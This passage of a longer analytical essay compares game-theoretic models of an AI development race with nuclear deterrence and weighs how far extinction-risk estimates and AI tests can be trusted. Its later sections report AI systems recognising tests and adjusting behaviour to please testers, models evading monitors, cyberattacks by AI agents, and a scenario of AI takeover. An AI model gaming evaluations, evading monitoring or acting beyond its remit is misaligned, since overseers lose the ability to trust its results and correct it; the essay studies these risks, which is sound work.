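Lackey's argument does show that the severity ratio is not the same for everyone. Countries without superintelligence could face coercion from whoever had it. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has faced something similar in Russia's nuclear threats, which *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) describes as a cover for aggression. Someone in Brazil or Indonesia might have reason to fear an American monopoly nearly as much as a Chinese one and would gain little if one replaced the other, but extinction would kill them too.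 People everywhere would therefore share the risk of trying to beat China, even though Americans and their allies would get most of the benefit.

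## Whether a shared danger restrains rivals: what the game models show

Extinction would kill the winner of an AI race as well as the loser, so a large enough danger of it could give both sides a reason to stop. Russell doubted that shared danger restrained the rivals in the Cold War. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he compared the standoff to the game of Chicken, in which two young men drive fast cars straight at each other. The first to swerve earns the other's contempt, and if neither swerves, both die.

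In a game of chicken, both drivers fear the crash, but a driver who expects the other to swerve will keep going, and the worse the crash would be, the more he may expect the other to swerve. Lackey points out that anyone who shows he understands the folly of holding firm gives his opponent a reason to hold firm. Russell thought statesmen might survive the game a few times, but that one day both sides would find losing face more dreadful than war.

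Lackey credits Russell with bringing this comparison into the study of nuclear strategy, but faults him for leaving out stable deterrence. By the late 1960s each superpower could retaliate after a first strike, and many of the dangers Russell described went away. The fear of nuclear war restrained both sides much better once attacking was almost sure to bring disaster and waiting was a good way to avoid it. Whether the fear of extinction can restrain an AI race depends on whether waiting is also a good way to avoid extinction.

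### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models two countries that each choose between developing human-level general AI at an ordinary pace and rushing by neglecting safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. If either country rushes, both lose an amount c because of the added danger. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one rushes, the other's chance falls to x.

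Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is one in four and c is only 1. A country that races alone has a three in four chance of 10 and a one in four chance of 2, so its expected payoff is 7 after subtracting c. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **United States races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

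This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 5, when both could have had 6 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

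Now suppose the danger is worse and c is 5:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | −1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

Racing against a country that holds back now brings 3 instead of 6, so neither side wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, since 1 is better than −1. This is a trust game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

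In the RAND model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game when the shared danger, c, is greater than (0.5 − x) × (A − B). That product is what a country expects to gain, before counting the danger, by racing against one that holds back. Here it is 0.25 × 8, or 2. A shared danger greater than 2 makes mutual restraint stable, but it doesn't make mutual racing any less stable.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an even simpler model to answer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, if one state holds back from building superintelligence, the other should too when the chance of losing control, multiplied by how bad that would be, exceeds the chance of keeping control, multiplied by the value of winning. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good,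 any chance of it above 10 per cent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than victory is good.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) also concludes that the race is a trust game, starting from assumptions that supporters of racing accept. A superintelligence that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The paper adds the dangers of preventive war and of a monopoly on power at home. So the more decisive superintelligence would be, the more dangerous it is to pursue, and a well-informed state should prefer that nobody pursue it.

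Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in a similar way, but with a weaker result. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma that gives 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. To allow for the dangers of a race and for doubts about whether the winner could dominate the loser, they lower the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than restraint under these payoffs, because both give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the other benefits they expect from cooperation, or on their claim that a rival is less likely to race against a state that holds back.

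### How much trust is enough?

In a trust game, an official has to judge how likely the rival is to hold back. With the numbers used above, holding back is the better choice if that likelihood is greater than 2 divided by c. When c is 5, she must think China is more than 40 per cent likely to hold back. The threshold falls to 10 per cent when c is 20 and to 1 per cent when c is 200.

This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections can be far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

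The official's choice depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. Suppose second place means lasting domination and is worth −30 instead of 2. When c is 20, the official needs a 50 per cent chance that China will hold back, instead of 10 per cent, before also holding back. People who fear domination more need better inspections before they can agree to a pause, even if they fear extinction just as much as others do.

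Inspections can themselves make a state less secure. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare, even though arms races are so expensive, because it is hard to show inspectors enough to prove that a state is complying without also showing them how to defeat it. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable while training AI still needs large data centres, because a state could keep them apart from the computers its armed forces use.

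Inspectors may also learn too much about how close each side is to finishing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the origin of most of these models, studies teams that can each gain speed by giving up some safety. In its model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more hostility between them and more knowledge of one another's capabilities. This knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows it is just behind also knows that giving up a little more safety could win the race. Tan likewise expects good monitoring to calm both sides while the finish is far off, but to set off a sprint when one side sees that the other is about to finish. Ideally, inspections would confirm that a rival is keeping to the limits without revealing how close it is to superintelligence.

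In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them succeeds. A country that races in one round can expect its rival to race in later rounds, which gives both a reason to hold back. This threat of retaliation works best when success is unlikely in any one round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. If the next round may be the last, the rival may have no chance to retaliate. On this account, the threat weakens as superintelligence gets closer, when the two countries most need it.

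### Pausing and still winning

None of this helps a state that is certain its rival will race. In the RAND model that state pays c whatever it does, so even an enormous c gives it no reason to stop. Roussel and colleagues built a model in which it can have one. They describe the situation with four variables:

- the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead
- the winner's advantage W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if both benefit equally
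- the cost C of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty σ, which determines how easily the weaker state can win by luck

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either races, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for safety, which removes the risk but slows it down. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. A catastrophe in this model can be much worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors had treated it as no worse.

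The variables determine which of four strategic worlds the two states are in. The table gives the values of C that lead to each world when the loser gets nothing and σ is 0.1. The last column is for a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | What happens | States are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
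| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Subversion is a problem for a country that hopes to use its lead to be careful. The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, but the follower sees the pause as its best chance to overtake. Only a higher C makes the follower pause as well.

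The most surprising figure is 8.9, the threshold above which a state pauses even though an equally capable rival is racing. It pauses because it might still win. Against a racing equal, a pausing state in this model wins 18 per cent of the time, and when it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points, from 15 per cent to about 12.3, but it also lowers the state's chance of a safe victory by 24 points, from 42.5 per cent to about 18. Pausing is worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least about nine times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. Someone who values victory no more than the world as it is today, and who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as domination, is almost exactly at that threshold.

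An 18 per cent chance of winning is hard to believe for a state that has really stopped. If its chance were 5 per cent, C would have to be at least 50, and if it had no chance, no value of C would be high enough. The result fits a state that closes its largest data centres less well than one that carries on more carefully.

The thresholds also depend heavily on quantities that nobody can measure. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so that luck matters more, the thresholds for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state with a C of 3 would then no longer need to trust its rival, because it should pause whatever the rival does.

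### Tan's cancellation result

Tan's model leads to a much bleaker conclusion, which is that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a state races. Two states are both able to deploy a superhuman AI, and the question is which will go first. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its AI works as intended and it wins a prize V. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe that does damage D to each state. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

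- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe does the same damage with the same probability in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever the prize is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose the AI has an even chance of working, the prize is 50, the damage is 100 and the cost of deploying is 1. The state that goes first can expect to lose 26, so it would be better off if neither state deployed. But it can expect to lose 50 by coming second, so it deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, the region runs from 2 to 102, and it widens as the damage grows.

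Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, which disarms the rival with probability π. If the strike fails, the rival retaliates and does damage D. A state that doesn't strike stays at peace and loses nothing, so striking is justified only if the prize is at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of acting. The table sets I to 1 throughout.

| Chance of success (π) | Damage (D) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AI first |
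|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 910 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,010 | 10 |

A first strike is harder to justify when weapons are more destructive or the chance of disarming the rival is smaller. But an AI's destructiveness does not affect the decision to deploy it.

The contrast comes largely from what Tan assumes about waiting. A nuclear state that waits loses nothing because its rival also waits, while an AI developer that waits loses (1 − π)D because its rival immediately deploys something just as dangerous. If the rival also held back, the AI developer would lose nothing by waiting, and the prize needed to justify deploying would be 102 in the first row, the same as for the nuclear strike. Conversely, a nuclear state that was certain its enemy was about to attack would have a much stronger reason to strike first.

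Tan acknowledges this assumption. He says the RAND model describes the time before a race, when each state can still choose whether to join, while his own describes a race already under way, in which he assumes the rival will accelerate. So the two models contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Before choosing a policy, a government must decide which model fits its situation.

The damage matters again if the two states are not equally careful. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of working and its rival's has only a 40 per cent chance. Letting the rival go first then adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the damage is 100, avoiding that extra risk is worth 10, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the state should go first even if there is no prize. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the damage,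 so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the keenest to race. The effect reverses for a state that thinks its rival is more careful, but few developers seem to think that of their rivals. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have each justified building AI partly by the dangers of leaving it to others.

Tan also considers how to make states wait. One idea is to promise the loser a share of the prize, but with a prize of 50 and the other numbers above, even 40 per cent would not stop the race, because it would raise the prize needed to justify going first from 2 to only 10. The share would have to be 49.5 per cent to make each state as cautious as the two would want to be if they decided together. Another idea is to make developers post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed an AI without a safety certificate. That could work for companies, but rival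 states have no common regulator to hold the money.

### Why the models disagree

These models differ in many details, but a single condition explains most of their disagreement about whether to pause when a rival is racing. Pausing is worthwhile only if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > loss from coming second.

If one state's pause does not lower the probability of catastrophe, the left side is zero however bad the catastrophe would be. This happens in Tan's model, and in the RAND model when the rival is certain to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause lowers the probability by 2.7 percentage points, so a bad enough catastrophe can justify pausing.

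In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, China has a 20 per cent chance of building it instead. A government that considers extinction and Chinese domination equally bad will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

Now suppose that extinction is ten times as bad as domination, and that a Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Holding back then leaves a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of domination. If domination counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.38, compared with 1 for going ahead, so the United States should hold back. But if China is certain to build, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent either way, and holding back only adds a 90 per cent chance of domination.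 The United States should then go ahead, even if extinction is a hundred or a thousand times as bad as domination.

A pause could lower the risk in other ways even if the rival keeps racing. The rival may feel less hurried and do more safety work. If this raised its AI's chance of working from 50 to 60 per cent in Tan's example, the prize needed to justify going first would rise from 2 to 22. The rival may also slow down because it has fewer new ideas to copy, as the follower does in Gan's model.

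Two racing projects may also be more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues assume that a single racer is enough to cause the full cost c, and acknowledge that states might choose differently if a second racer added to the risk. Suppose, in their model, that the cost is 1 when one country races and 5 when both do. Mutual restraint is still worth 6 to each country. A lone racer gets 7, the country that holds back gets 3, and if both race they get 1 each. This is a game of Chicken, in which each country wants to race if the other will stop, and to stop if the other will race. The danger would then probably stop one of them, but both would have a reason to appear committed to racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later set of RAND models, also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

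### What evidence would help

Governments could learn more about several of these assumptions before relying on them. For example, researchers could check whether a pause would slow a rival by tracking Chinese progress when American companies delay releasing a model or keep it for internal use. If Chinese developers fall further behind, they depend on American work, and a pause would gain more time than it seems to. If they keep the same pace, a pause would mostly give up the American lead.

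Whether extra time makes a rival safer depends on what its developers do with it. Anthropic spent part of a recent delay fixing security problems. It would be more useful to know what Chinese companies do when under less pressure, such as whether they hold back a model that fails a safety test. It would also help to compare dangerous behaviour in AI systems built by careful and hasty developers. If both groups' systems have similar failures, it matters less who finishes first, and the saviour premium is mostly an illusion. If the failures are concentrated in hurried projects, slowing even one of them reduces the risk.

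Accidents offer a more direct test of the models, because the models predict different effects. In the RAND model and the one by Roussel and colleagues, an accident that convinces both governments that the danger is greater should make restraint easier. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" will change little unless it also changes who bears the losses from a catastrophe or how much the winner gains, and that it will cause a state to speed up if that state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's.

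Roussel and colleagues think governments already take the danger more seriously. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These are weak signs of restraint, because a government can sign a declaration or open an institute without slowing any project.

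The response to the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was mixed. Several company heads supported a slowdown, which fits the models in which shared danger restrains rivals, but Trump wanted to keep America's lead, which is closer to what Tan would expect. Neither government has yet delayed a major project of its own because of an accident. Such a delay would be much stronger evidence than anything their leaders have said.

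## Where the probabilities come from and how far they can be trusted

Somebody has to supply the probabilities in the game models of an AI race. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 per cent chance of catastrophe on surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate for human extinction is often about 5 per cent. They chose a higher figure because a catastrophe can fall short of extinction and because many researchers gave at least 10 per cent. If they had used 5 per cent, and a pausing state still had an 18 per cent chance of beating a racing equal, pausing would be worthwhile only if the gap between defeat and catastrophe were more than thirty times the gap between victory and defeat. With their 15 per cent figure, the threshold is about nine times.

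### 81 years without a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the easier case because it has a historical record. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, independently of other years, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of one in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
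| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
| 1% | 44% | 26% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 96% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gave the actual outcome less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, the long peace rules out a constant yearly risk above about 3.6 per cent, but no lower risk. It is very weak evidence for choosing between a risk of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent, since a peace this long is only about twice as likely at the lower figure. The peace would have to last about 330 years to be twenty times as likely at the lower figure.

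Yet the choice between deterrence and disarmament can depend on which of the two figures is right. At 1 per cent a year, the risk over thirty years is 26 per cent. Fifteen times that is more than 100 per cent, so deterrence fails Lackey's fifteen-to-one test however likely a one-sided attack on a disarmed country would be. At 0.1 per cent a year, deterrence passes over the same period if a disarmed country would have more than about a 44 per cent chance of suffering a one-sided attack.

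Near misses add some information, but somebody has to judge how near they were. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. This could be seen as a narrow escape or as a sign that people check a warning before they act on it. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between a third and a half. If he was right, those two weeks carried as much risk as 81 years with a constant yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.9 per cent.

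In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye, who belonged to the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, says Kennedy's estimate did not necessarily refer to an unlimited war. Interviews with participants 25 years later suggested that even a slight prospect of nuclear war had deterred Kennedy, despite America's much larger arsenal.

Nye mainly objects to treating years as independent, like coin tosses. He thinks war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been more likely in 1962. If so, the 3.6 per cent ceiling applies only to an average over very different years, and is little help in judging how dangerous the present one is. Nye makes an arithmetic slip in describing the argument he is attacking, though it doesn't affect his objection. He says that a 1 per cent chance of war every 40 years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years, but the correct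 figure is about 87 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take about 18,000 years.

He also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of war is 1 per cent this year and people cut it by a fifth every year after that, the chance that war ever happens is only about 5 per cent. Rendall and colleagues' near-certainty that deterrence will eventually fail therefore depends on the yearly risk not falling in this way. But Garwin's assumption is demanding, because the risk would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent after ten years and 0.01 per cent after twenty, and nobody could check from the record whether it had. If people cut the risk by only a twentieth each year, the total would be about 18 per cent.

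We can use the historical record to refute only the most confident predictions. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", and he was wrong. If he had said 30 per cent, we still could not tell whether he had been right.

### Asking people about AI

Superintelligence has no comparable record. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths so far to give a useful trend. Extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to today's AI rather than the systems people are worried about.

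So researchers ask people what they think. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues carried out the largest such survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), questioning 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Participants answered different versions of the question about extinction. In each version, "extinction" includes an equally permanent and severe loss of human power.

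| What might cause extinction | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points. About 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction.

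The second row of the table is odd. Losing control of advanced AI and being wiped out by it is one way that advances in AI could cause human extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Nobody answered both versions of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but mentioning a particular way for things to go wrong seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

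Wording had an even larger effect on other questions. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. They also cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

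The estimates also depend a good deal on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered nearly the same extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most. The audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered after two more years of rapid progress.

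A similar problem affects the researchers' survey, since only 15 per cent of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. They may have learned something that worried them, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried, and the survey cannot show which. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety. It also reports the most extreme expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which are 99 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI.

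Debate does not always bring experts' estimates closer together. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, tried to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Very few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

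Some recent statements are far more alarming. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their own goals, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

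When Patel (2026) asked for a number in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In September, an Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, 2026).

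A 10 per cent risk in one year is far worse than the 5 per cent that the typical researcher gave in 2023 with no deadline. Part of the difference is that Christiano is one unusually worried person and the 5 per cent is a median. But the evidence had also changed. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano could cite hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The researchers clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. That is a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but its implications for whether people could control superintelligence are less clear.

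### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

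They do not think a good track record helps either, because it comes from predicting ordinary events. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Even so, under a standard scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

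Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, though there are also pressures to underestimate the risk, such as the salaries of people who build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive, and add that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom.

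Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should be helpful in that case too. It would be hard to answer this objection by pointing only to the unreliability of the numbers, because a government that adopts only policies worth having when the risk is negligible will act much as if it knew that the risk was negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to make extinction more likely, which is itself a comparison of two probabilities.

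Their argument about legitimacy is better. A government that closes down an industry owes its citizens a reason they can examine, and "the median expert said 5 per cent" is a poor one. But the people AI developers put at risk are owed a reason too, so both sides bear a burden of proof.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasts as one tool among several. Hickman argues that putting a number on a belief lets others hold people to account for their predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI milestones, but deny that someone who is good at predicting milestones must also be good at predicting extinction.

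Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours rejects the claim that the chance of an unprecedented event must be 50/50 because nobody can know it. He would ask anyone who makes this claim for the chance of an all-out nuclear war in the next hundred years, in the hundred years after that, and in the whole two hundred. They would have to answer 50 per cent each time, but those answers are consistent only if a war in either century guarantees one in the other, which is absurd.

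Wiblin is right that "50/50" is a definite claim and usually a bad one, but his argument does not apply to people who decline to give any number, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. It does show that they can still rank some outcomes by likelihood, since a war at some point in two hundred years is at least as likely as one in the first hundred. Kavka relied on this kind of ranking, and decision rules that don't require probabilities may be able to use it.

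### Russell's missing bombs

A decision can also go wrong because of a fact that somebody already knows. Between 1945 and 1948, Bertrand Russell repeatedly urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, first through a new confederation of nations and later over atomic energy specifically. Lackey reconstructs his argument as utilitarian. Once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a two-sided nuclear war would be likely sooner or later. A small one-sided war now would be less terrible than a huge two-sided war later, so if the Soviets refused the ultimatum, the West should fight while only it had the bomb.

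If the later, two-sided war would kill fifteen times as many people, this reasoning favours the smaller war whenever the later one is more than about 7 per cent likely, which is not an absurd estimate. But the reasoning also assumes that the smaller war would be won quickly and would prevent the later one. Russell wrote in January 1948 that the smaller war might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin".

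The United States did not have the weapons for such a war. It had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. In 1947 exercises, nearly half of its strategic bombers failed to take off, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the following year, none completed its mission as planned. The Harmon report, a 1949 military study, found that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. Lackey concludes that a preventive war in 1948 would have massacred innocent Russians and left the Soviet Union occupying continental Western Europe, the kind of domination Russell was trying to avoid.

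In November 1945, Russell told the House of Lords that the Soviet Union would probably have the bomb within a few years. He was right, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, did not expect it before 1965. But Russell was wrong about how many bombs existed, which was a closely guarded secret. When someone at a meeting in London in 1948 asked why he expected a quick victory, he answered only that people who knew had told him so. Lackey thinks he should still have allowed for his own ignorance.

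Arguments for racing or sabotage depend on facts such as how many months ahead the United States is and whether a cyberattack could stop a rival's training run for long enough to matter. Officials can investigate both, and an answer would often be more useful than a better guess about the chance of extinction. But they may have to rely on informed sources, such as AI companies, that have a commercial interest in the answer.

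### What testing can teach

People can run experiments on AI, which is a large advantage over nuclear war when estimating probabilities. There are only 81 years of history to count for nuclear war, but testers can give an AI system ten thousand chances to do something dangerous. If it never does, the same arithmetic that gave a ceiling of 3.6 per cent a year for nuclear war gives a ceiling of about 0.03 per cent per attempt for the dangerous behaviour.

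The calculation holds only if the AI behaves the same way outside the test. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported Christiano's warning in Toronto that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the tester wants. If so, even ten thousand test results are poor evidence of how the AI behaves elsewhere, just as readings from a visible speed camera are poor evidence of how fast people drive on other roads.

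Tests can also be too easy. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

In August Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report lists several ways this assessment could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly in larger models.

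Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

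They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, and not finding one is reassuring only if the methods work. Their best guess rested on the models' limited abilities, so it will become less reassuring as models become more capable.

More access helped only to a limited extent. In November METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's report, about AI that automates AI research, after seeing a great deal of private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published findings had several plausible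 interpretations. The removed material included most of what METR had found most informative, so a government reading the published version has to take much of the conclusion on trust.

Better tests could still narrow some of the uncertainty. Researchers can measure how often present systems deceive people or evade their monitors, whether a safeguard catches them, and whether a training method that works on one generation of models still works on the next. If the method kept failing on larger models, that would be strong evidence against racing. If it kept working, that would be weaker evidence for racing, because superintelligence might differ from every system tested so far. Testing helps much more with the loss-of-control column of the policy table than with the other two, because no experiment on a model can show whether China would attack a data centre or what it would do if it won.

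### When the policy changes the probability

Most published estimates do not belong in any single cell of the table, because they do not specify a policy. Someone who answers 16 per cent to a question about extinction from AI may think the risk is 30 per cent in a race and 2 per cent under a mutual pause, and that a race and a pause are equally likely. Someone else may think the risk is 16 per cent in either case. They give the same answer, but the first has a very strong reason to want a pause and the second has none.

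Christiano's estimates are more useful because he ties them to what developers do. His figure of about 10 per cent for the next year allows for some chance that they slow down, and he put the risk at "significantly more" if they go ahead at full speed. EconoTimes (2026) reported that he put the chance of a takeover near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies do not act to prevent it. An official would also need his estimate of the risk if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not.

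Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used an asteroid to explain the difficulty. If astronomers found one heading for Earth and were sure that people would deflect it, they could truthfully put the chance of extinction near zero, but it would be disastrous to conclude that nobody needed to deflect it. One can instead ask what would happen if people did nothing about the asteroid, but there is no such baseline for AI, because if people did nothing there would be no superintelligence, and companies do some safety work anyway to sell a reliable product.

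Estimates can also change the policies they assess. If a warning frightens governments into an agreement, the disaster may never come, and whoever gave the warning will look foolish.

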